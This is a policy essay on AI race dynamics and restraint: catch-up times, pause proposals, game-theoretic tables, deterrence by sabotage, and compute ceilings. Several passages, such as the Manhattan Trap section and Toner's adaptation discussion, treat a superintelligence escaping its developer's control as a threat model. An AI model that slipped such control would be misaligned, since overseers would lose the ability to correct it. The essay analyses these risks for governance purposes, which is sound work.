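David Sacks, who used to run Trump's AI policy, replied differently. He said a company frightened by its own unreleased models should slow down and stop pretending it needed permission. He suspected Amodei of wanting rules that would protect established companies from newcomers. But even a sincere company may have reason to want common rules if rivals are close behind, since it could lose its position by slowing down alone. Sacks also pointed out that developers could face large legal claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. This legal risk gives American rivals a reason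 to be careful too, though it probably puts less pressure on Chinese ones.

The argument against holding back has three premises: the rival would continue, it would catch up, and the result would be worse than if the leader had carried on.

Whether a rival would continue depends partly on why it is building AI. A company mainly afraid of falling behind might welcome a chance to slow down, while one that wants the technology for its own sake would not. Even stopping the current rivals might not be enough. Pilz, Heim and Brown warn that during a long pause, the access effect will gradually let new developers build what the original ones have agreed not to.

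It is more plausible that rivals would catch up with the leader than that they would overtake it. If the leader stops, rivals have less to copy as they get closer. To take the lead, they must be able to do original research and afford the compute for it, so evidence that they are good at copying is not evidence that they would build something more advanced. A leader that keeps going also gives them something better to copy.

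People who say the result would be worse can mean that the rival would be less careful or that it would use AI for worse purposes. Andreessen was mainly concerned with purposes, as is Aschenbrenner when he writes about military power. Neither man's concern shows that a Chinese developer would be more likely to lose control of its AI. If the main danger is an accident, how careful the rival is matters more than its politics.

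A made-up example shows how the premises interact. Suppose a leader has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it hurries and 3% if it slows down, while a rival that overtakes it has a 10% chance. If q is the probability that slowing down lets the rival overtake, the total risk from slowing down is:

3% × (1 − q) + 10% × q

This is below 5% if q is less than about 29%. If the rival's risk were 30% instead of 10%, q would have to be below about 7%. If the rival were no more dangerous than a leader in a hurry, slowing down would reduce the risk unless the rival was certain to overtake. The possibility that somebody else might build the system is therefore not enough reason for the leader to hurry.

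The example is also about a leader that slows down alone, whereas Amodei was asking several developers to slow down together. To reject his proposal, Trump's side has to show that an agreement would fail. Cowen thought international cooperation was not a realistic option. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion piece in the Washington Free Beacon, makes the same claim, arguing that a treaty did not stop nuclear weapons from spreading. They did spread, but only nine countries have them, and many more could have built them. The comparison supports the case against a pause only if a few countries breaking the rules would make a pause pointless.

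### Preparing for wide access

Other people who expect capabilities to spread want society to prepare for it, which does not require the leader to go faster. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling which systems exist and who gets them becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such controls block useful applications along with harmful ones. They want more work on adaptation, which they define as reducing the harm expected from a given capability once it has spread to a given extent.

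Toner wrote her essay in reply to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards. She accepts most of their reasoning, agreeing that AI may soon make it much easier to attack power grids or create biological weapons, that some people will try, and that a single success could kill thousands or millions. But she does not think indefinite restrictions can work, because the level of capability they are meant to control keeps getting cheaper to reach.

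She asks readers to imagine that making a nuclear bomb took less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch the big enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective. With AI, she says, a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a gaming laptop only a couple of years later.

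Toner's "adaptation buffer" is the period between a frontier model gaining a dangerous capability and that capability becoming widely available. During that time people know what attackers will soon be able to do, and can prepare. For cyberattacks, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, adding the best available AI to defensive software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biological attacks, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing broad vaccines and antivirals, stockpiling protective equipment and improving disease monitoring. She says she is no expert in either field and offers these only as examples.

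Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a capability, for instance by waiting a year or two before they publish a model's weights. Researchers can also lengthen it by forecasting the capability earlier, so that work begins before the capability exists. Anthropic used a buffer when it restricted the release of Mythos Preview.

The best AI models could help with defence. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI, the United States needs to build a robust digital immune system* (2025) proposes models that learn what normal activity looks like, flag departures from it such as phishing emails or malicious DNA designs, and contain the threat. This works best when the defender's model is well ahead of the attacker's. If the two models are about equally good, a defender with more compute can still run many more copies. Pilz, Heim and Brown point out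 that defenders may need to enter sensitive networks, act without human approval or read private messages, so better defence could mean less privacy.

A careful leader has some reason to stay ahead, because it can use its advanced models for defence. If it stops just short of a dangerous capability, another developer may reach that capability first, and there may be no warning and no better model to defend with. But the leader would lose this benefit if it raced on to the next dangerous capability before anyone had prepared for the last one.

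The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for preparation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread and to change society in roughly the way earlier general technologies did, and want resilience to be the main policy against catastrophic risks. They think drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence would make things worse. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarises the four kinds of resilience they propose:

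- **Society in general:** protecting democratic institutions and civil society.
- **The basis for later defences:** building the technical and policy skills that defenders will need.
- **Measures that help in any case:** steps worth taking however AI develops.
- **Measures for normal technology:** steps that help if AI stays under human control.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with nuclear weapons in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. The limits were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, a physical material that governments can monitor. A policy that depends on one chokepoint fails if someone gets round it, whereas resilience relies on many defences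 in different places.

For now, frontier training has its own chokepoint in the supply of advanced chips. Toner thinks export controls could realistically limit how many organisations can build the largest clusters, even though they are useless against someone with eight chips in a basement. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison is therefore stronger for capabilities that are a few years old than for new ones.

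### Capabilities with no adequate defence

Preparation helps only if a defence exists and people can build it in time. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom gave a general reason to doubt this. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no known way to put one back. So far the balls have been white, for beneficial technologies, or grey, for mixed ones. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

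Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history of nuclear weapons. In reality, a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He asks what would have happened if someone could have made one at home by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Only a tiny share of people would want to destroy a city, but among billions that is still a lot of people, and no amount of preparation would make cities safe from them.

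Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make it extremely likely that civilisation will be devastated, unless humanity leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. The world also has no reliable way to solve its most serious coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would cause destruction even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true. He argues that if it is, safety might require very intensive policing and much stronger global governance, though he recognises that both could lead to tyranny.

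The access effect makes the hypothesis worrying when applied to AI. A capability that is fairly harmless while only three careful companies have it might be catastrophic once anyone can afford it. Pilz, Heim and Brown give an example from biology, where even a very good model of proteins might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat weaker model. They think that if a capability favours attackers this strongly, governments may have to restrict it before it spreads, though this would be difficult.

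Toner's objection to permanent restrictions still applies to such a capability, because training a model that has it will keep getting cheaper. But someone with an AI-generated design for a virus still has to obtain DNA and laboratory equipment. Governments can control both, so they may still be able to limit biological attacks after the AI and the knowledge it provides become widely available. Attacks on software don't require comparable materials, so defenders have to fix the software.

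Neither approach offers much protection against an AI that nobody can control. Toner says she is much less confident that adaptation would work in that case, because people have long experience of misused tools but none of machines more capable than themselves. A careful developer could recognise that a model was uncontrollable and refuse to deploy it, but, as Pilz, Heim and Brown note, the ability to build another like it would continue to spread.

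## The view that developers can agree to hold back

If nobody can control a system and no defence against it exists, developers can still agree not to build it. People who favour such an agreement accept that rivals could follow a leader, but argue that few could do so and that other developers would see them trying.

The data centres that train frontier models are large enough to show up on satellite images, and their chips come from very few factories. As long as that is true, an agreement to hold back needs the consent of only a few companies and governments. A leader also gives up less by agreeing to stop if it expects rivals to catch up soon.

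### The Manhattan Trap

Some Americans want a national project, modeled on the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, to reach superintelligence before China. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that such a project would defeat its own purpose. They grant that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. The case for racing depends on both assumptions, but Katzke and Futerman argue that the same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous.

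One danger of racing is war. A superintelligence could disable a rival's nuclear weapons, so China or Russia would have reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before the United States finished building one. The United States might avoid an attack in three cases, none of them promising. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. It might keep the project secret, but a project that large is hard to hide. Or its rivals might expect to win themselves, but that would mean the race was too close to leave any time for safety. Better security doesn't solve the problem, because rivals who can't steal the research have more reason to attack.

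A race also makes it more likely that the developer loses control of its AI. To give its developer a decisive advantage, an AI has to beat every rival military and every other AI of its day. That probably requires a very fast jump in capability, since gradual progress would give rivals time to catch up or intervene. Methods of control would have to keep working through the jump, and if they failed, the developer would face an AI stronger than its own military. Katzke and Futerman say that people who believe in the decisive advantage should worry more about losing control than people who don't, but they don't say how likely that loss is.

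Even an obedient superintelligence would threaten democracy at home. The company, project leader or officials in charge of it would have the same advantage over the rest of the country as the country had over its rivals. That would make a coup much easier, and a hurried, secret project would give the public little chance to prevent one.

Mateusz, writing for Convergence Analysis, the research group where Katzke works, doubts that either the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the governments it wanted, and China is much closer to it in strength. If neither country can gain a decisive advantage, they have little reason to race, but a race could still leave them in a dangerous stand-off like the Cold War.

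The argument is weaker against more modest aims, such as the lead of a year or two that Anthropic wants. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that a country can pursue a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence.

### Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma

People who think a race is inevitable often have in mind the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in which each side does better by betraying the other. The version below uses made-up numbers. Each pair gives the outcome's value to the United States first, then its value to China.

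| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **US races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 12 by racing and 10 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, and China faces the same choice, so both race and each gets 1. This outcome is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its choice alone.

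Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma instead. These are their numbers, in the order that fits their text (their own table has the two unequal pairs the other way round):

| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now if China holds back, the United States gets 10 by holding back too and only 2 by racing. If China races, the United States still does better by racing, getting 1 instead of 0. There are two equilibria, one where both countries hold back and one where both race. Each country prefers that both hold back, and races only if it expects the other to.

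The tables differ only in what a country gets by racing while its rival holds back, which is 12 in one table and 2 in the other. Katzke and Futerman's three dangers are reasons for the low number, though they don't all apply equally to a country racing alone. It might still provoke an attack or end up with a dictator, but with nobody close behind, it could take its time over safety. Someone who thinks it would take that time, and that its rival wouldn't dare attack, could reasonably put the number above 10.

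Even in a trust dilemma, each side needs some confidence in the other. Let p be the probability, as the United States sees it, that China holds back:

Value of holding back = 10p

Value of racing = 2p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + p

Holding back is better if p is more than 1/9, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that checks on an agreement wouldn't need to be close to perfect. But they also give an example in which a government would sensibly race. The government sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. Being the only one to hold back is much worse in this example than in the table, so the agreement needs much better checks.

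Companies are probably closer to being in a prisoner's dilemma than states are. A company that races while its competitors hold back gains customers and investors, and its data centres are unlikely to be bombed. For companies to hold back, something therefore has to make racing alone less attractive, such as a law with penalties.

An agreement also has to cover something that inspectors can recognise. Katzke and Futerman draw on research into why arms control is rare, which finds that inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often expose military secrets. Agreements work best when the military version of a technology is easy to tell from the civilian one and the economy doesn't yet depend on the technology. AI in general meets neither condition, but Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need the very largest data centres and nobody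 would yet rely on the result.

That distinction looks less clear in late 2026 than it did in 2024. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Claude, the AI model Anthropic sells to the public, now writes more than 80% of the code that goes into the company's own systems. The same model can be both a commercial product and a tool for building its successor. Proposals for restraint differ mainly in what they would restrict.

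### A ceiling on training

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft international agreement in November 2025 that draws the line at the amount of compute in a training run. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform:

- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP:** nobody may train a model.
- **From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP:** developers may train under monitoring.
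- **Further training of an existing model:** developers may use up to 10²³ FLOP.

Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 20 times the main limit. People could keep using existing models, but developers would stop building larger ones.

Under the draft, the United States and China would lead the coalition, but almost everyone in the field would have obligations. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it where inspectors could monitor it. Researchers would have to give up work that brings superintelligence closer, partly because better methods would let developers do more within the same limit on computing power.

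The draft lets new developers enter the field but applies the same ceiling to every developer, whether it is OpenAI or a company that has never trained a model. Members could take action against an outsider that tried to build a superintelligence.

### A slow climb with many developers

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group headed by Kokotajlo, wants development to continue much more slowly. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents the group's recommended policy, Plan A, as a detailed scenario.

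ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* summarises the timetable. In 2029 the United States and China agree to stop developing new models for a time, though people keep using existing ones. By 2030 most of the world's countries have joined a consortium that manages development. Over the next five years developers raise AI's capability in stages, but no further than the level of the best human experts, and by 2035 AI does about 85% of all work. Capability stays at that level until 2040 while researchers learn to train honest AI and to verify that they have succeeded, and developers go on to superintelligence only after that.

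Under the plan, companies would publish all their AI research so that other countries can see what they are doing. The two leading powers would let dozens of companies around the world catch up, and would let third countries have a share of the chips and robots so that nobody has a monopoly. Both powers would also accept "mutually assured compute destruction", the plan's term for each being able to destroy the other's computing capacity. Of the main proposals, this one does the most to allow new developers.

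The last stage works like a safety-case regime, in which a developer may not proceed without a safety case, which is a documented, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the scenario, the consortium loosens its limits only after researchers have confirmed that the AI is safe, and existing AI systems keep checking their successors.

The group does not want to start that way. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, prefers to begin with caps on the compute that companies use for AI research. He thinks people will inevitably disagree about whether a model is too dangerous, because anyone assessing the risks has so little knowledge to go on. With a cap, officials can count chips without settling that question.

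Plan A also depends on unusually good leaders. Semafor's *View* compares parts of it to a fairy tale, because world leaders set aside politics and greed. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the text, explains that in the scenario America makes only good choices, while other countries behave naturally and try to thwart it when they have reason to. The plan therefore makes no allowance for American mistakes. The AI Futures Project replies that the plan is a recommendation, not a prediction, and that few other proposals include a detailed account of how they would succeed.

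Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest in *How to pace the US frontier* that the United States could start with domestic limits, without waiting for a treaty, and extend them later. The domestic limits would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse methods to steal.

### Rules for companies at the frontier

Amodei's plan starts with what a single company can do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps in September:

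1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators roughly the access that its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. The second step needs government support, partly because competitors that agree to limit what they develop may break competition law. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) advises companies on how to reduce this risk.

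Amodei thought slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers. He now thinks one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn from current models how to build AI well and how it goes wrong.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned some of this into five principles for American law. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and embedded evaluators would become compulsory. Companies could not use a significantly more capable model to help improve future models for the first 60 to 90 days. The authorities could block training or deployment if a model's safeguards had not kept up with its abilities.

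Lifland welcomes the waiting period but thinks it is too short. Using a model with wide uncertainty, his group estimates that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so an agreement with China can't be left until last. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to go further and ban superintelligence permanently.

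According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become.

Amodei assumes that "a sizable number of actors" can build powerful AI, and his proposals cover some new developers. They apply to any company at or near the frontier, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains, so they would cover a new American developer once it got close to the frontier. They would cover a Chinese developer only if the third step succeeded. Until then, Amodei relies on export controls to hold it back.

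Amodei also hopes that a leading company can set an example that others copy, for instance because good safety practices attract staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that staying in front to set this example also encourages the others to race to superintelligence. Amodei acknowledges the tension and says that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or part of its lead.

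### The threat of sabotage

Restraint might not require an agreement. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states can deter one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that brings a rival close to dominating the world. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction". A state would start by spying on the project and secretly interfering with its training runs. If that failed, it could launch cyberattacks on the data centres or their power supply, and as a last resort it could bomb them. Each side knows the other can do this, which should discourage both from trying for dominance.

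In the prisoner's dilemma table, the threat lowers the 12 that a country gets by racing alone. If it falls below 10, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium, even if neither country cares about the other dangers of a race. Governments don't have to sign anything, but they need good intelligence and the means to attack, and they have to accept that their own projects will remain vulnerable.

The scheme assumes a small number of powerful states. The three would mostly try to keep everyone else out, using the controls on chips and weights that Toner criticises.

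Such threats could easily lead to war. An attacker has to act before the rival's system is finished, so it has to guess how close that system is, and if it waits for better evidence it may be too late. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the runners-up in a race regularly resorted to direct military conflict. If Mateusz is right that nobody can get a decisive advantage, countries could even fight to prevent an advantage that no one would have gained.

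Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that data centres are already vulnerable, so states will have the option of attacking them whether or not anyone makes it a policy. Governments can make this safer by stating clearly what they would attack and when, building data centres away from cities, and allowing inspections. This is a good argument for managing the threat, but not for relying on it alone. The threat is probably most stable as part of a deal like Plan A, where published research leaves states with less to guess about.

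### Whether restraint protects the companies already at the top

Rules that slow everyone down may benefit the companies that are already ahead. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, argues that Amodei's rules would let established companies with many lawyers write the regulations and shut others out. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes a similar complaint from the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which said that Amodei wanted to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

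One reply is that the rules apply only at the frontier. A small company would not need an embedded evaluator, and evaluators and tests should cost fairly little relative to the budget of a company that can afford a frontier training run. If the threshold stayed fixed while training got cheaper, the rules would burden start-ups more, because more of them would cross it.

Some limits also help followers. If nobody may go beyond a ceiling, the leader has to wait while the others catch up. Amodei's waiting period applies to models with significantly greater capabilities, so a follower with a weaker model might not have to wait. Export controls, by contrast, are meant to keep Chinese companies behind, so the Global Times has a point about that part of the plan.

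Legislators can also reject rules that mainly protect incumbents. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want any measure to avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies or creating a regulator that someone could misuse to concentrate power in a few companies.

### Whether restraint concentrates power

A body that can stop the most advanced AI projects in a country or the world is very powerful. Le Pogam complains that Amodei discusses at length how to make AI trustworthy but never how to do the same for the officials who could switch it off. The problem would be worse with an international body, since a company could not escape a bad decision by moving abroad.

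Amodei wants a well-defined procedure for blocking a model, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. He would also let American states pass stricter laws and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, so that companies would face checks besides the federal regulator. Lifland doubts that any procedure can avoid contested decisions, but would still rather have a government make them than let companies judge their own products.

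The AI Futures Project answers that a race would concentrate power far more. If a company built superintelligence that obeyed it, a few people, or even one, could control the world's only such systems for some months. How convincing this is depends on how long rivals need to catch up. People who expect a long or decisive lead have more reason to fear the winner than the regulator. But if several companies would build superintelligence within weeks of one another, competition would limit the power of each, and a single body in charge of them all would look more dangerous.

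Plan A tries to avoid both problems by spreading AI among many companies and countries. That makes it harder for anyone to dominate, but many more developers have to keep the agreement.

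## How long followers have taken to catch up

All three views depend on how long a follower needs to match the leader. Recorded intervals range from four months to seven years, across very different technologies and definitions of catching up.

| Technology | Leader | Follower | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, first test, July 1945 | Soviet Union, first test, August 1949 | 49 |
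| Atomic bomb | United States, first test, July 1945 | Britain, first test, October 1952 | 87 |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI announces it, February 2019 | Two students publish a close copy, August 2019 | 6 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI publishes its paper, May 2020 | DeepMind trains a better model, December 2020 | 7 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI publishes its paper, May 2020 | Meta releases an equally good model, May 2022 | 23 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI releases it, March 2023 | Anthropic releases a better model, February 2024 | Almost 12 |
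| o1 | OpenAI releases a preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek releases R1, January 2025 | 4 |

### The atomic bomb

The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years, until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, had thought the Soviet Union might need as many as 20 years. As late as the summer of 1949, the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

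Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. Soviet physicists had a lighter and more powerful design of their own, which they tested in 1951, but the project's political leaders wanted the one that had already worked. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the stolen information, which would mean that espionage saved perhaps two or three years.

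Days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American government itself released the Smyth Report, an official history of the atomic bomb project. The report explained how the project had produced its uranium and plutonium but left out the design of the bombs. A Russian translation appeared within months.

The bombing of Hiroshima showed the Soviet Union the most valuable fact about the atomic bomb, that it could work. The Soviet project had been small until then, but two weeks later Stalin put his secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a crash programme. It is hard to say how many months this knowledge saved, because nobody knows when Stalin would otherwise have funded such a programme.

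The Soviet Union spent most of the four years building an industry, because knowing how to make a bomb did not supply it with uranium or reactors. It had very little uranium ore in 1945, and its first reactor for making plutonium started up only in June 1948. Britain had also learned a great deal, without spying, because its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. But it decided to build a bomb only in 1947, had much less to spend, and tested one three years after the Soviet Union.

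The United States did less with its nuclear monopoly than theories of decisive advantage might suggest, and it never attacked the Soviet bomb project. It dropped two bombs on Japan within a month of its first test. After the war it proposed international control, which the Soviet Union rejected, and it kept building bombs slowly. It had about a dozen in 1947 and about 50 in 1948, which may not have been enough to defeat a country as large as the Soviet Union. When the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in 1948, the United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, although those aircraft could not carry atomic bombs.

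Walker credits human scruples for this restraint, but they are probably only part of the explanation. The leader also had few of these weapons for much of its monopoly. A shortage would limit the developer of a first AI system less, since it could run as many copies as it had chips for.

Later weapons have been harder to imitate. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli's *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) compares two attempts to match the leading military power of the day. HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship that made older ones obsolete, entered service in 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship within three years. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005. China's J-20 followed more than eleven years later, and its engines were still inferior despite extensive industrial spying.

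Gilli and Gilli attribute the difference to complexity. A modern fighter combines so many parts, materials and lines of code that experienced engineers and suppliers hold much of the knowledge needed to make one, and spies have trouble getting it from them. Complexity may not explain the whole difference, because Germany in 1906 was about as industrially advanced as Britain, while China began well behind the United States. Stealing a trained AI model also differs from stealing a fighter's plans, because the thief gets the finished product and doesn't have to manufacture it.

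### From GPT-2 to o1

Rivals have since far surpassed all four AI models. The research organisation Epoch AI scores o1 at about 143 on its Epoch Capabilities Index. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) released for anyone to download in June 2026, scores about 153.

A second team matched GPT-2 in less than four months, but the public had to wait six months for a comparable model. In late May 2019, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a set of models as large as the GPT-2 series and specialised in writing fake news stories. They had begun work only in April. Like OpenAI, they held back the largest version, but they sent it to researchers who asked by email.

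The copy of GPT-2 that Brown University students released in August 2019 was the first full-size one that anyone could download. Shevlane notes that it was generally slightly worse at predicting text than the original but better than OpenAI's second-largest version. In September the software company Salesforce published a model that was slightly larger than GPT-2 and easier to steer. OpenAI released the original in November, and one of Shevlane's interviewees acknowledged that the rival models had contributed to the decision. Shevlane estimates that OpenAI's caution added four to seven months before someone with bad intentions could have downloaded an equivalent model.

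A replication of GPT-3 took much longer to reach the public. Ben Cottier studied the model's spread in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022). He counted a model as a replication only if it had the same architecture, was trained from scratch and scored within 2% of the original. Meta achieved this with OPT-175B after 23 months. DeepMind had trained a better model, Gopher, after only seven, but did not publish its paper until the following year. The length of OpenAI's lead therefore depends on whether the rival is DeepMind or another developer.

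The follower paid much less than the leader:

| Cottier's estimates | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | OPT-175B (Meta) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| Compute including experiments and failed attempts | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Even so, few organisations could build a model like GPT-3. Cottier was 85% confident that in the two years after GPT-3's publication, every publicly known model like it came from a company that did machine-learning research and had more than $10 million, working either alone or with a university or state body. He knew of no university, small company or government laboratory that had built one on its own.

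Money could partly make up for skill. Cottier estimated that with about $2 million to spend on compute, only the best three to seven laboratories had the people and hardware to replicate GPT-3. With about $10 million, a developer could afford more mistakes and would need only about four people with two years' experience between them. Using a finished model was far easier. Once Meta and others had shared the weights of their models in 2022, hundreds or thousands of people had the skill and equipment to run one.

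Cottier also guessed that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor the research on scaling behind it, somebody else would have discovered one or the other in 6 months, with a range of 1 to 18 months. Publication therefore saved followers some time, but secrecy would probably not have delayed them by years.

GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days before Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it, and no model since has led for as long. The public index has no scores for models released before 2023, so an earlier model could have led for longer, though Epoch thinks this unlikely.

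DeepSeek answered o1 quickly, but the exact interval depends on which version of o1 is counted and what counts as matching it. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI's preview of o1 and one month after the full version. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of research on freely available models, describes R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. On the Epoch AI index, however, even an improved R1 from May 2025 scores 142.0 against 142.7 for o1, though the difference is well within the margin of error. If matching o1 means scoring at least as high, the interval runs to a later model, such as the one scoring 145 that the Chinese technology company Alibaba released in July, seven months after the full o1.

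### How often the lead has changed since GPT-4

After GPT-4, 17 more models topped the index by June 2026, and their median time in the lead was about seven weeks. The longest lead among them was o1's, at 98 days.

These figures understate how long companies kept the lead, because a company's top model was often replaced by another of its own. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until OpenAI's o1 replaced it, and the company stayed ahead for 194 days in a row. OpenAI led again for seven months in 2025, from the release of o3 in April until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. Three more OpenAI models took first place during that time.

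Some changes of lead are also too small to mean much. Epoch AI counts any higher score as a change of lead. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but each score's margin of error spanned more than 10 points. Epoch says several leads would have lasted moderately longer if it had counted only statistically significant changes.

### How far behind the followers are

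A model can lose first place within weeks while most other developers remain months behind. Several groups have measured how far behind they are, mainly for Chinese models and for open-weight ones. These categories overlap heavily, since the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese.

Epoch AI finds that every model to reach the frontier of its index since 2023 has come from the United States. Others use the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines different tests. For example, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses it to find when a closed model first reached each open model's score. The main independent evidence on models' skill at attacking computer systems is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

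| What the tests cover | Follower | Date or period | Lag in months | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch index) | Chinese models | Since 2023 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| General capability (Epoch index) | Open-weight models | October 2025 | 3 | Epoch AI |
| General capability (Epoch index) | Open-weight models | January to May 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| General capability (Epoch index) | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 | scaling01 |
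| Artificial Analysis index | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 3.4 | yaroslavvb |
| Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 | scaling01 |
| Cyberattacks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | July 2026 | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| Cyberattacks | GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |
| Assembling furniture, from photos | Open-weight models | September 2026 | About 7 | Epoch AI |

Most estimates for 2026 fall between three and seven months, but they differ on whether the lag is growing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a slight widening for open-weight models, from three to four months. AISI found that the lag had shrunk for cyberattacks, where it had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

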